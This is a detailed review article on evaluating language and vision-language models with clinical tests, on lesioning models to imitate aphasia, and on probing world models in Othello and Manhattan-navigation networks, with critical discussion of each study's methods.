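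A doctor who saw these scores in a person would probably suspect visual form agnosia, a difficulty in perceiving shapes after brain damage. That condition usually impairs object recognition as well. Storrs knows of case reports of people who recognise objects but fail simpler tasks, and calls this "an incredibly rare pattern of deficits in a human". In the models, the cause may be the training data rather than anything like a stroke. Storrs suggests that their training images have many captions that name objects and few that describe the exact length or position of a line.

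### Results from newer models

Those three models are now two years old, and later systems have improved unevenly. *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* (2025) reports that models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were 92 to 100 percent accurate at comparing the sizes of objects in computer-generated scenes, against 93 percent for people. On questions that combined several views of a scene, the models scored 70 percent or less, while people scored over 90. *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* tests whether models can compare two images or follow a line. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 barely beat guessing on two versions of these tests that people find trivial.

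Models differed widely in 2026. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested four products on an eye chart where the reader reports which way each symbol points. In fast mode, GPT got 97 percent right and Gemini 43 percent. Gemini gave the same answers on 96 percent of repeats, so its errors were consistent. They tended towards "right" whatever the symbol, while Claude's tended towards "down". On a chart where every symbol pointed up, Gemini and Claude both scored about zero in fast mode. A chart with only one direction can therefore make a model score near zero or near perfect depending on which answer it tends to give, much as a list of questions whose answers are all yes would.

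*VRIQ* (2026), a visual reasoning test modelled on IQ tests, shows how quickly the best systems have improved. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 53.1 percent, compared with 26.8 percent for 17 other models. The three models' averages on the test's five parts ranged from 34.6 to 72.2 percent. None of these studies reused the 51 tests, so they don't show how many a current model would fail.

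Object recognition is still the models' strong point, but a system can score highly without seeing as people do. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, showed 80 silhouettes to 45 systems, 15 of which were image-processing networks that don't produce text. Thirty-four were more accurate than the ten people in an earlier experiment. The researchers also used a version of kappa to measure whether each system failed on the same silhouettes as people. Only four of the 34, led by Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with people as well as people agreed with one another. The rankings are imprecise because a very accurate system makes few errors on 80 pictures, but most systems fell clearly short of that level of agreement.

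### Card sorting, hidden tokens and missing pieces

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, March 2026) evaluates ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, with three tests that neuropsychologists use for reasoning, memory and flexibility. Each test comes in text and image versions.

In Raven's Progressive Matrices, the solver sees a three-by-three grid of patterns with one missing and works out what belongs there. For a text version, researchers replaced the patterns with strings of characters that follow rules, such as growing by two characters at each step. They argue that both versions measure the same ability to reason about new problems. But people averaged 81 percent on the pictures and about 44 percent on the strings, while models generally did better on the strings. Whether a model scores "above human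 level" therefore depends on which version the tester picks. Grok 4 Fast, for example, scored 69 percent on the multiple-choice strings, well above the nine people who tried them.

In the spatial working memory test, a token is hidden in one of eight boxes. Once found, it moves to a box that hasn't held it yet, and the search starts again. The score is

S = (tokens found / tokens required) × (1 − avoidable errors / valid guesses).

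Someone who finds all eight tokens in 40 guesses, four of which reopen a box they should have known was empty, scores 1 × (1 − 4/40) = 0.9.

People have to remember which boxes they have opened. A model called through a programming interface keeps nothing from one turn to the next, so the researchers sent it every earlier move and its result each time. The model therefore didn't need to remember its moves, but it still had to work out from the record which boxes were possible.

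Haznitrama and colleagues measured how the record affects people's scores. Eleven participants averaged 0.900 without it and 0.981 with it, and they attributed their errors to forgetting. The record therefore removed most of the test's difficulty for people. A model that scores 0.90 with the record matches people working from memory but scores below people who also have the record. Withholding the record from the model would not restore the original test, because the model would have no information from earlier turns to remember. A tester could instead let the model write its own notes and show it only those on the next turn, which would at least test which information it keeps.

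The researchers conclude that people struggle to hold information, while models struggle to use information they already have. The image results suggest that much of the models' trouble has a simpler cause, misreading the pictures. GPT-5's score rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when text accompanied the pictures, so it could evidently work out where to look next and had probably misread the pictures. Weaker models sometimes chose boxes that didn't exist. The strongest made more errors such as reopening empty boxes, but misreading the grid could cause those too. Scores also varied between identical runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on the easy image version, with a standard deviation of 0.38.

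The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test measures how well someone adapts when a rule changes. The solver matches cards by colour, shape or number, learning only whether each match was right. The rule changes after five correct matches in a row. The score for each rule is 5 divided by the number of guesses it took. The record reveals less in this test because it never includes the current rule, and people's scores rose only from 0.782 to 0.838.

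The record may still change the best strategy. Suppose the three rules each sort every card differently. A solver who doesn't expect the rule to change wastes one guess on the old rule, then has an even chance of picking the right one of the other two. Getting five correct answers therefore takes six or seven guesses, for an average score of about 0.77. A solver who sees the whole record can notice that the rule always changes after five correct answers and switch at once. This takes five or six guesses and raises the average score to about 0.92 through counting rather than adapting to feedback.

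More of the ten models reached the human range on card sorting than on the other tests. When weaker models failed the image version, they had usually found the right rule and then stopped following it. Haznitrama and colleagues also ranked the versions of the memory and sorting tests by difficulty. Only the rankings for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched people's rankings about as closely as people's rankings matched one another.

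The models' average score on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on 11 ordinary benchmarks, so the benchmarks alone would have given most of the ranking. Contrasts within a test are more useful, such as the difference between results on the same boxes with and without text.

### Norms from another population

A norm describes how a particular group of people performs. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers shouldn't read a model's score on a human test as a measurement of a human trait, just as nobody would declare a robot arm dead because a heart monitor read zero. Their argument rests on measurement invariance, the requirement that a test relate to the underlying ability in the same way in both groups. In a simple version, the score on item i is

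Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ,

where ξ is the ability, λᵢ is how strongly the item depends on it, αᵢ is the item's baseline and εᵢ is noise. If α or λ differs between people and models, equal scores needn't mean equal ability.

A person and a model can score differently on a yes-or-no test even if they understand equally much. Suppose each understands half the questions, and on the rest the person guesses yes and no equally often while the model always says yes. On questions whose answer is yes, the person will average 75 percent and the model 100. Something similar happens with personality questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reviews evidence that models tend to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and that their answers don't group into the five traits found in people.

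A cutoff for impairment needs even more than invariance, because it is used to infer what is wrong with someone. Wilson and colleagues set theirs at 8.90 out of 10. It caught 40 of 44 people with aphasia and wrongly flagged 2 of 39 without it. They had left out five stroke patients with badly slurred speech who didn't seem to have aphasia, and four of these also scored below 8.90. The cutoff was therefore already unreliable for people with a problem it wasn't built to detect.

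What a low score means also depends on how common aphasia is among the people tested. More than half the people in that study had it. If only 1 in 100 did, about 15 percent of the people flagged by the same cutoff would have aphasia. Models don't have strokes, so no such rate exists for them, and a score of 8 can't make aphasia more or less likely.

*MindShift* (2025) defends applying a human cutoff to models. It used the MMPI, a clinical personality questionnaire with a scale for inconsistent answers. Clinicians traditionally discard results above 80 on that scale. Models that scored above 80 also gave untrustworthy results, while those that scored below it answered related items consistently. This is some evidence that the inconsistency scale works for models, but a scale that detects inconsistency will tend to agree with another measure of consistency in any respondent. The result also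 doesn't show that the questionnaire measures personality in the models that pass.

Human scores are still useful for judging a model's performance. If someone wants a model to check whether pictures hang level, it helps to know that most people would do it better. The Auckland results support that comparison, but not a diagnosis. They also do not justify predicting that the model can't recognise a banana, though that would be a reasonable worry about a person with the same scores on lines and shapes.

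### When the test is in the training data

Clinicians try not to give a patient the same items twice, so Wilson and colleagues made three matched forms of their battery. They published all three with score sheets in 2018 for anyone to use. Several of the Text Aphasia Battery's questions appear word for word in that article, including the one about cutting the grass with an axe. A model may have seen these questions in training, which makes a pass even weaker evidence but does not excuse a failure.

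Contamination is well established for personality tests. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) examined 21 models and four common questionnaires. The models could recall items accurately, recall how they were scored, and adjust their answers to reach a requested score. Tangtartharakul and Storrs mostly avoided contamination by using test images that weren't available online or that they generated themselves. Haznitrama and colleagues also generated new strings for the text version of Raven's matrices.

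New items don't hide the procedure, though. In the usual card-sorting test, the examiner doesn't warn the person that the rule will change, and working this out is part of the task. Training data that covers much of the web probably includes descriptions of the test that mention the change. Haznitrama and colleagues told their human participants that the rule would change periodically, which makes the comparison fairer but the test less like the clinical one. A tester could instead keep one rule for the whole session. A model that relies on feedback should stay with that rule, while one that relies on descriptions of the usual test may abandon it even though it still works.

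## Do language models break down as people with aphasia do?

Researchers mostly use clinical tests to compare how many items models and people get right. Others have compared how models and people fail, and one group has compared activity inside models with activity in patients' brains. In *Comparison of Large Language Model with Aphasia*, Watanabe, Inoue and colleagues (2025) reported that four language models resemble people with receptive aphasia, which mainly affects comprehension.

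### The energy landscape study

The human data came from brain scans of people who were resting in a scanner with no task to do. Watanabe and colleagues divided the cortex into nine networks and marked each one as active (+1) or inactive (−1) at every moment, which allows 2⁹, or 512, patterns. They gave each pattern V an energy,

E(V) = −Σ hᵢσᵢ − ½ Σ Jᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ,

where σᵢ is the state of network i, hᵢ is its tendency to be active, and Jᵢⱼ is the tendency of networks i and j to be in the same state. They chose h and J to fit the scans, on the rule that a pattern's probability is proportional to e^(−E). Common patterns therefore have low energy. If one pattern's energy is lower than another's by 2, it occurs about e², or 7.4, times as often.

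*A similarity between language models and aphasia points to diagnoses for both*, a press release from Watanabe's research centre in Tokyo, IRCN, compares the brain's state to a ball on an uneven surface. The ball comes to rest in deep dips but keeps rolling through shallow ones. The researchers simulated 100,000 steps of this movement for each person. They measured how long the ball stayed in each dip and how often it moved between dips.

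They summarised both measures with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. The coefficient is 0 if the ball spends 10 steps in each of four dips, and about 0.68 if it spends 1, 1, 1 and 37 steps in them.

People with Broca's or anomic aphasia had more even staying times than stroke patients without aphasia. People with receptive aphasia had more uneven movement between dips. The researchers recorded each model's internal activity while it processed or continued a short text, and sorted its units into nine clusters to stand in for the brain networks. All four models were very uneven on both measures, which placed them near the people with Wernicke's aphasia.

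But only six people in the study had Wernicke's aphasia. The other 46 in the receptive group had conduction aphasia, which mainly affects repetition and largely spares comprehension. The group therefore poorly represents people who speak fluently without understanding. However, more uneven movement within the group was associated with poorer comprehension (a correlation of −0.53), so the measure may reflect something about comprehension in people.

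The researchers compared GPT-2's staying times with those of the six people with Wernicke's aphasia and found no significant difference. This is weak evidence that they are alike, because a test with so few people would reliably detect only a difference of more than about one standard deviation. The resemblance is also incomplete, because the models' staying times clearly differed from those of the controls, but those of people with conduction aphasia did not.

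The models' inputs were short passages taken at random from web pages or Wikipedia. The researchers didn't ask the models questions or score answers, so the study can't show that models with more uneven activity understand less. The models were also small or old. The version of GPT-2 tested had 124 million parameters, and the largest model had 13 billion. ALBERT, with 18 million, doesn't generate text, so the researchers applied its single repeated layer to its own output 200,000 times. A measure that gives similar results for ALBERT and for Llama-3.1, which can write fluently, is unlikely to be detecting fluent speech without understanding.

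Watanabe and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits, including the small patient groups, and call for tests of larger models. They also say that models' false statements may have a different cause, such as inaccurate training data, from the symptoms of aphasia, and that speech in Wernicke's aphasia is less cohesive and less complex than models' text. "We're not saying chatbots have brain damage," Watanabe says in the press release. The paper nevertheless suggests that engineers might one day diagnose a model from its internal activity. That would require evidence that the measure predicts which models give wrong answers.

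### Damaging a model to imitate a type of aphasia

Lesioning a model means disabling or disturbing parts of it to see which abilities fail. This gives more direct evidence than recording the model's activity, because the researchers know exactly what they changed.

Wang and Li (2025), in *Finding Modularity in Large Language Models*, damaged a Chinese vision-language model and asked it to describe a drawing from the Boston Diagnostic Aphasia Examination. They compared its wording with descriptions by 51 people who had Broca's, Wernicke's or global aphasia. They concluded that Wernicke's aphasia was fairly easy to reproduce and Broca's was the hardest. Global aphasia seemed easiest, but the output that counted as global aphasia included random symbols such as "t-000}". Matching output to the most similar patient group always produces a match, even when the output is unlike anyone's speech.

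Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Brains and Models*, used a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them (here 8 of 64). The researchers imitated Broca's aphasia by scrambling the experts that mattered most for a grammar test, and Wernicke's aphasia by scrambling those that mattered most for judging whether sentences had similar meanings. They report that the resulting output closely resembled the speech of people with each type of aphasia.

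Part of that result follows from the choice of experts, since a model whose grammar is damaged will write less grammatically. The researchers then froze the damaged experts and retrained the others on everyday dialogues, which restored much of the lost performance. They compare this to rehabilitation, but retraining would improve almost any damaged network, so the model's recovery is weak evidence about how patients recover.

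In a follow-up study, *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), researchers used patients' speech to choose which components to damage. They trained copies of two models on transcripts from people with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia and noted which components contributed most to learning each style. They then damaged up to 2 percent of those components and gave the models a text version of the Western Aphasia Battery. Targeted damage lowered the Aphasia Quotient more than the same amount of random damage.

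The quotient can't show that the damage produced two types of aphasia, because people with Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia can have the same quotient. The cutoff for aphasia, 93.8, is also a weak reference point, since the undamaged models scored just above it, between 93.97 and 94.82. Separate scores for fluency, comprehension, repetition and naming would be a better test.

Wang and colleagues also used a classifier that labels sentences as Broca-like or Wernicke-like. It gave the intended label to 80 to 95 percent of outputs from the copies trained to imitate patients, not the damaged models. The evidence that damage produces distinct types is mostly a few sample answers. Asked "How are you today?", one model with Broca-targeted damage answered "Yes", and one with Wernicke-targeted damage answered "You are not an AI model." Many kinds of damage could produce a one-word answer like "Yes".

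### Scoring all the symptoms

In May 2026, a much larger study by Roll, Kries and colleagues, *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, examined whole patterns of symptoms. They damaged five models with about a billion parameters each. In each experiment they chose one table of weights in one layer and set between a quarter and all of those weights to zero. This produced 112,426 outputs, which an automated scorer checked for the symptoms in their Text Aphasia Battery. They scored 6,000 texts from AphasiaBank, a collection of recorded speech, in the same way, five-sixths of them from people with aphasia and the rest from people without it.

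| Symptom | AphasiaBank texts | Model outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Difficulty finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Wandering off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

Some of these differences depend on the procedure. The model figures include undamaged models and many lesions that had little effect, which lowers the rates of most symptoms. The models always chose the most probable next token, which makes loops more likely. But Roll and colleagues found a different mixture of symptoms even when they analyzed the mixture separately from the total number of symptoms.

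The symptoms also occurred together in different ways in the 561 human and model texts that experts had rated for the battery. Of the 171 possible pairs of the 19 symptoms, 33 had a correlation above 0.2 in texts from people with aphasia, compared with 3 in the model texts. Fifty of the 306 human texts fitted a textbook description of an aphasia type, and none of the 255 model texts did. Because only about one in six human texts fitted, matching models to textbook types would be a doubtful goal even if it were achieved.

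Roll and colleagues found that the effects of damage depended on where it occurred. Damage to early layers caused more problems with grammar and meaning, while damage to layers somewhat past the middle caused more hesitations and sound-like errors. Damage to attention, which lets a model draw on earlier tokens, had somewhat different effects from damage to the feed-forward parts, which process each token separately. Some lesions also resembled some types of aphasia more than others, as earlier studies had reported, but the resemblance was small compared with the differences.

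The study relied on small models, and a larger one responded differently to damage. When the researchers disabled parts of single layers in a model with 7 billion parameters, they detected no symptoms. Symptoms appeared only after they damaged several parts at once, seemingly because larger models have more spare capacity.

### Searching for damage that sounds like aphasia

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (October 2026) took the opposite approach and searched for damage that would produce a chosen type of aphasia. The researchers trained a classifier on transcripts of people retelling the story of Cinderella or explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Its five categories are Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia, conduction or anomic aphasia, healthy speech, and "model scrambles", which covers stray brackets, loops and other output that no patient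 would produce.

The search disabled attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. It first switched off each head alone and ranked the heads by how much the model's answer then resembled the target (aphasia of any type, Broca's or Wernicke's). It then switched off more and more heads in that order until the classifier gave the target a probability above 0.5, and restored any that weren't needed. This worked in 38 of the 42 combinations of seven models, two tasks and three targets, and in 54 of 66 with four newer models added. Human experts agreed with the classifier on 90 percent of the damaged models' answers, so the search's success wasn't merely due to the classifier's mistakes.

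The models with Broca or Wernicke lesions rarely showed the intended type of aphasia on other prompts. When the researchers gave them the other story task and five further prompts, the models still wrote badly, but only 1 of 184 answers had the intended type. In a person, Broca's aphasia isn't limited to telling one story. The lesions for the two types also overlapped. The median pair shared 54 percent of the heads in the smaller lesion, and the overlap overall was about three times what chance would produce.

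The lesions seem to have worked mainly by disrupting how the models processed the prompt. When the researchers restored the heads while the models processed the prompt and left them off while the models generated the response, 53 of the 54 lesions lost their effect. Judging the cause from the style of the output would therefore have been misleading, since even halting output that looked like a problem with producing language could begin with a problem in processing the prompt.

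The same study also tried steering, which adds something to a model's activity instead of disabling a part. The researchers had each model read transcripts from patients and from healthy speakers and averaged its internal activity for each group. The steering vector at layer ℓ is

v = (mean activity on patients' transcripts) − (mean activity on healthy speakers' transcripts).

They added a multiple of v to the activity at that layer while the model wrote. This steering carried over to new prompts much better than damage did. When the researchers steered towards Broca's aphasia, at least one of two experts labelled 44 of 76 answers as Broca-like, and at least one labelled 9 as Wernicke-like. When they steered towards Wernicke's, 44 of 77 answers were labelled Wernicke-like and 13 Broca-like by the same standard.

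This is good evidence that the models represent something about how each group speaks, but not that they share the patients' difficulties. An actor who has studied recordings could imitate Broca's aphasia without having trouble forming sentences, and the vector likewise comes from examples of such speech.

The researchers also tried to reverse the lesions by removing the matching direction from the damaged models' activity. The answers lost the target label in 53 of 54 cases, but 52 of them became scrambles. Removing a random direction eliminated the label almost as often. The aphasia-like answers were therefore easy to disrupt, but disrupting them did not restore normal writing.

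### Matching individual patients

Picture naming allows a closer comparison, because everyone sees the same items. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) gave the 175 pictures of the Philadelphia Naming Test to LLaVA 1.6, a vision-language model whose language part has 13 billion parameters. They added random noise to the weights of one layer at a time and tried to reproduce the results of 278 people with aphasia. Each result had seven counts, one for correct answers and six for different kinds of error. The model's count matched a person's if the difference was within a tolerance based on how much people's results vary when they take the test twice.

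For 97.8 percent of patients, the researchers found damage that matched at least six of the seven counts. They chose from 200,000 runs, with 50 random variations of each of 4,000 settings. When they used each setting's typical result instead of its best one, the figure fell to 55.8 percent.

They also drew only five settings at random for each patient. At least one of the five matched on six counts for 34.9 percent of patients. When they drew each count separately, which broke the links between the counts, the figure was 25.8 percent. The way the model's errors vary together therefore helped, but much of the matching came from having counts in the right range. For matches on five counts, the way the errors vary together gave no advantage.

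In a November study, *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) asked whether the same pictures cause the same kinds of error in patients and the damaged model. Matching error rates can't show this, because a patient and a model can each call ten animals by the wrong animal's name without getting any of the same pictures wrong. They compared the model with 88 patients, using about 37 million naming attempts by the model. For each kind of response, they ranked the 175 pictures by how often patients gave that response and by how often the model did, then correlated the two rankings.

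| Response | Example | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "cat" for a cat | 0.50 |
| Unrelated word | "table" for a butterfly | 0.44 |
| No response | Silence or a failure to name | 0.42 |
| Related in meaning and sound | "dragonfly" for a butterfly | 0.41 |
| Invented word that sounds similar | "flitterfly" for a butterfly | 0.35 |
| Related in meaning | "dog" for a cat | 0.32 |
| Real word that sounds similar | "mat" for a cat | 0.11 |
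| Invented word that sounds different | | 0.08 |

The last two correlations were not statistically significant. The researchers had predicted this, because LLaVA works with pieces of written words and has no stage that assembles speech sounds. They had also predicted four of the six positive results, which makes the pattern more convincing than one found by searching the data. Errors that produce similar-sounding invented words fit the pattern less well, because they also depend on sound but had a correlation of 0.35. Yang and colleagues suggest that these errors occur on words that are hard for both patients and the model, but for different reasons.

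"None" is a little too strong for errors that are real words and sound similar. The correlation for those errors reached 0.27 when the researchers damaged one layer. That figure will be somewhat inflated because it is the highest from the 40 layers they tested, but the model may have learned a little about sound from spelling.

The other correlations are moderate. A correlation of 0.50 means one ranking accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the other, and a correlation of 0.32 means it accounts for about a tenth. General difficulty could explain much of this agreement. "Stethoscope" and "microscope" were hard for both patients and the model, but they are also long and fairly uncommon words. As with item consistency in semantic dementia, a better test would check whether the model helps predict patients' errors after accounting for word length and frequency.

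Before damage, the correlation for correct answers was only 0.13. The undamaged model named most of the pictures correctly, which left few errors to compare, so this low correlation doesn't show that damage made the model more like a patient. Even after damage, the model resembled the patients mostly in which pictures were hard. When failures to respond were excluded, the patients' most common kind of error on a picture never matched the model's.

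Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, tried to link models' errors to places in the brain. They trained a program to predict the location of a stroke from a patient's naming errors. They then gave it the errors of a damaged model and compared the predicted stroke with the real strokes of the five patients whose errors were most like the model's. The match was better than chance in 67 percent of the naming conditions.

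But the program had learned from patients which errors go with which strokes, so even a made-up list of errors should tend to produce a plausible location if it resembled a patient's. The result supports the link between errors and strokes in people, but it adds little evidence that the model is organised like a brain. Fridriksson and colleagues say they aren't claiming that the model and the brain share a mechanism.

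### Why the studies disagree

The studies used different standards for a match and chose the damage in different ways.

| Study | What had to match | Choice of damage | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Li | The most similar patient group | Each component in turn | Every type appeared |
| Roll and colleagues | Rates and combinations of symptoms | Each component in turn | Largely unlike patients |
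| *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* | The label of one answer | Search for the target label | 38 of 42 settings |
| Yang and colleagues, July | One patient's error counts | Best of 200,000 runs | 97.8% of patients |
| Yang and colleagues, November | The same errors on the same pictures | Results over many settings | Six of eight categories |

An aphasia label is the easiest standard for a model to meet, especially when every output must receive one. In the October study, a version of Wang and Li's method reached the target in only 2 of 42 settings when "model scrambles" was a possible label. The winning method had an advantage because the classifier that judged success also guided it, but experts had also identified outputs from the older method as scrambles.

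Searching raises the success rate further. If a proportion q of lesions matches a target by luck, the chance that at least one of N independent lesions matches is

1 − (1 − q)^N.

With q at 1 percent, a single lesion will rarely match, but a search of 200 lesions has an 87 percent chance of finding at least one match. A search can therefore succeed even when the overall resemblance is poor. A match shows that a model can produce a certain output, but researchers have to sample every kind of damage to learn what it usually produces. A researcher who finds a match should test the same lesion on new questions, a test the October lesions failed.

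How a model picks its words also affects the comparison. Roll and colleagues applied no penalty for repetition in their main analysis, and loops were the most common symptom. The October study used a penalty because some of its models looped even without damage. In a smaller test with a penalty and some randomness, Roll and colleagues still found differences between attention and feed-forward damage, but the symptoms combined differently. A claim about how a model breaks down should therefore hold under more than one way of choosing words.

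### What damage can reveal about an intact model

Damage studies can show that a component is necessary for some behaviour under the conditions tested, and that two abilities depend on partly different components. Suppose that disabling one component makes a model fail every question about where Ann's keys are, however worded, but leaves its grammar and other answers intact. That would be good evidence that the component carries or uses information about the keys. If the model failed only on one familiar wording, the component would seem more likely to store a phrase.

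None of the lesioning studies here did this kind of test. They mostly tested damaged models on speech or picture naming. The October study included short comprehension and repetition questions, and the damaged models got a median of 4 out of 15 right, but the same models had scored only 8.5 before the damage. On multiple-choice questions about global facts and world history, the median lesion cut the probability of the correct answer by more than half, but that could reflect either lost knowledge or general disruption. The researchers usually used a damaged model's Cinderella story only if the model answered yes when asked whether it knew the story, but a model that answers yes to every question would pass.

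Removing a component may have little effect even if the intact model uses it, because other components can compensate. Damage can also put a model into states that never occurred during training, so its failures may partly result from these unfamiliar states. Roll and colleagues addressed this by replacing weights with their average instead of zero, and got similar results. The failures are therefore less likely to be due to the choice of zero, although average weights are also abnormal. It is therefore risky to assume, as neuropsychologists often do with patients, that damage only takes something away.

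Selective failure also can't establish that a model understood anything before the failure. Tearing pages out of a phrasebook could produce a dissociation by removing the greetings and leaving the directions, even though the phrasebook never understood either.

For the same reason, aphasia-like output from a damaged model doesn't explain why an intact model makes false statements. To find out why, researchers have to test the intact model on questions whose answers depend on the facts of a situation.

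## Tests of whether a model tracks the state of a world

The clearest tests use small artificial worlds, such as a board game or a street map, because a program can work out the true state after every move. Researchers can then compare that state with the model's answers and internal activity.

### Reading and editing a game board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the discs' current colours, which a list of past moves doesn't show directly.

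Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games, each a list of random legal moves. They never showed it a board or the rules. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time. They trained another version after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was 0.02 percent, so it wasn't just recalling whole games.

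The researchers then trained probes to tell from the network's activity whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe got 1.7 percent of squares wrong, compared with about 26 percent for probes of an untrained network. Linear probes, the simplest kind, got more than 20 percent wrong. A follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), found that linear probes work if researchers label each disc by whether it belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of by colour. A probe may therefore fail only because the network represents the information in a different form from the one researchers tested for.

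A successful probe is also limited evidence, because it doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe finds. The past moves determine the board, so any network that keeps a record of the moves contains the state of the board in some form.

To test whether the network used the board, Li and colleagues changed it. They adjusted the activity x in small steps,

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x,

where α sets the size of the step and L measures how far the probe's reading is from a board with one square altered. They then let the network finish its calculation. If it uses the board, its predictions should now fit the altered one. On average, the predicted moves had 0.12 errors per position, counting both missed legal moves and illegal ones, compared with 2.68 without the edit. For positions that no legal game can reach, the edit reduced the errors from 2.59 to 0.06. These positions provide the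 best evidence, because no training game contained them.

An edit like this is also more informative than a lesion. Many kinds of damage would make a network predict illegal moves, but an edit that produces the legal moves for a different board is hard to explain unless the network uses the board to choose its moves.

Othello-GPT is a small network that learned one game. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) trained seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and found that they too learned the layout of the board.

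### Different routes to the same corner

Researchers can also test whether a model has a world model without examining its internals. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes two measures for worlds with a fixed set of states and rules. The first, sequence compression, tests whether a model allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. The second, sequence distinction, tests whether it correctly identifies which continuations differ after two histories that lead to different states.

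Suppose two east-west streets cross two north-south streets, forming a square. All the streets are two-way, and a taxi starts at the southwest corner. A simple program always tells the driver to reverse the last move.

| Moves so far | Corner reached | Legal next moves | Program's next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| East, north | Northeast | South or west | South |
| North, east | Northeast | South or west | West |
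| North | Northwest | South or east | South |

The program always makes a legal next move, although it has no record of where the taxi is. It fails on compression because it allows different moves after the first two routes, which end at the same corner. It fails on distinction because it allows the same moves after the first and third routes, which end at different corners.

To score a pair of histories, let D be the continuations that are legal only after the first history, and let Dₘ be those that the model allows only after the first. Slightly simplified, the scores are

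precision = |D ∩ Dₘ| / |Dₘ| and recall = |D ∩ Dₘ| / |D|.

For the first two routes, D is empty but Dₘ contains "south", so precision is 0. For the third route compared with the first, D contains "east" but Dₘ is empty, so recall is 0.

Checking only whether the next move is legal can be very misleading. Vafa and colleagues give the example of Connect 4 with 1,000 rows, where a program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions because the columns are rarely full.

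### The map of Manhattan

They applied the measures to networks trained on taxi directions on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with varied street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks. All three suggested a legal next turn almost 100 percent of the time.

| Training routes | Location read from activity | Compression (precision) | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 75% detours |
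|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

For the detours, the researchers sometimes replaced the network's turn with a random legal one. All the streets stayed open, although press accounts described the test as blocking 1 percent of them. The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 turns. At a detour rate of 1 percent, about a third of routes of that length (1 − 0.99⁴⁰) would include at least one detour. Almost as many routes failed, so one detour usually seems to have been enough to make a route fail.

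The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by each network's directions. Even the random-walk network's map had impossible streets, including some labelled northwest that ran east and some that would have needed flyovers. As a control, they added random errors to correct directions at this network's error rate, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one. The network's errors were therefore not random, but they could still have been concentrated in certain situations.

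In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk network and concluded that it has a highly accurate internal map. For 99.6 percent of intersections, they could tell from the network's activity at least 90 percent of the time when the taxi was there. They also edited the taxi's position, as the earlier researchers had edited the Othello board. In 200 test cases, the network chose the turn that would reach the destination from the edited position 93 percent of the time. It never chose that turn without the edit, and it did so only 8 percent of the time after edits using random intersections.

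The network also tracks the direction of the destination. When the researchers removed this information, the network still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

Beckmann and colleagues attribute the impossible streets to the network losing track of the taxi's position. The network represents thousands of intersections in a few hundred dimensions, so the signals for different intersections overlap. The signal for the true position becomes weak when the taxi has made many turns and is still far from its destination, and the signal for a wrong intersection can then exceed it. This combination almost never occurs in training, where rides typically start 9 moves from the destination. In the test used to draw the map, the typical distance was 32 moves.

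When the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct position, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent. This resembles giving a patient a cue, which can give away the answer. Here it mostly doesn't, because the added signal came from the network's own activity, which already contained the information about legal turns. But success with detours rose only from 63.1 to 71.9 percent, so losing track of the position is at most part of the problem.

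The new analysis also found that the network can represent two routes as ending at the same intersection and still fail the compression test because the rest of the journey is difficult. In all 146 pairs of routes that the researchers inspected, the network's activity showed the correct shared intersection after both routes, yet 94 pairs failed the test. Moving the destination farther away, with the routes unchanged, lowered the compression score from 0.983 to 0.167.

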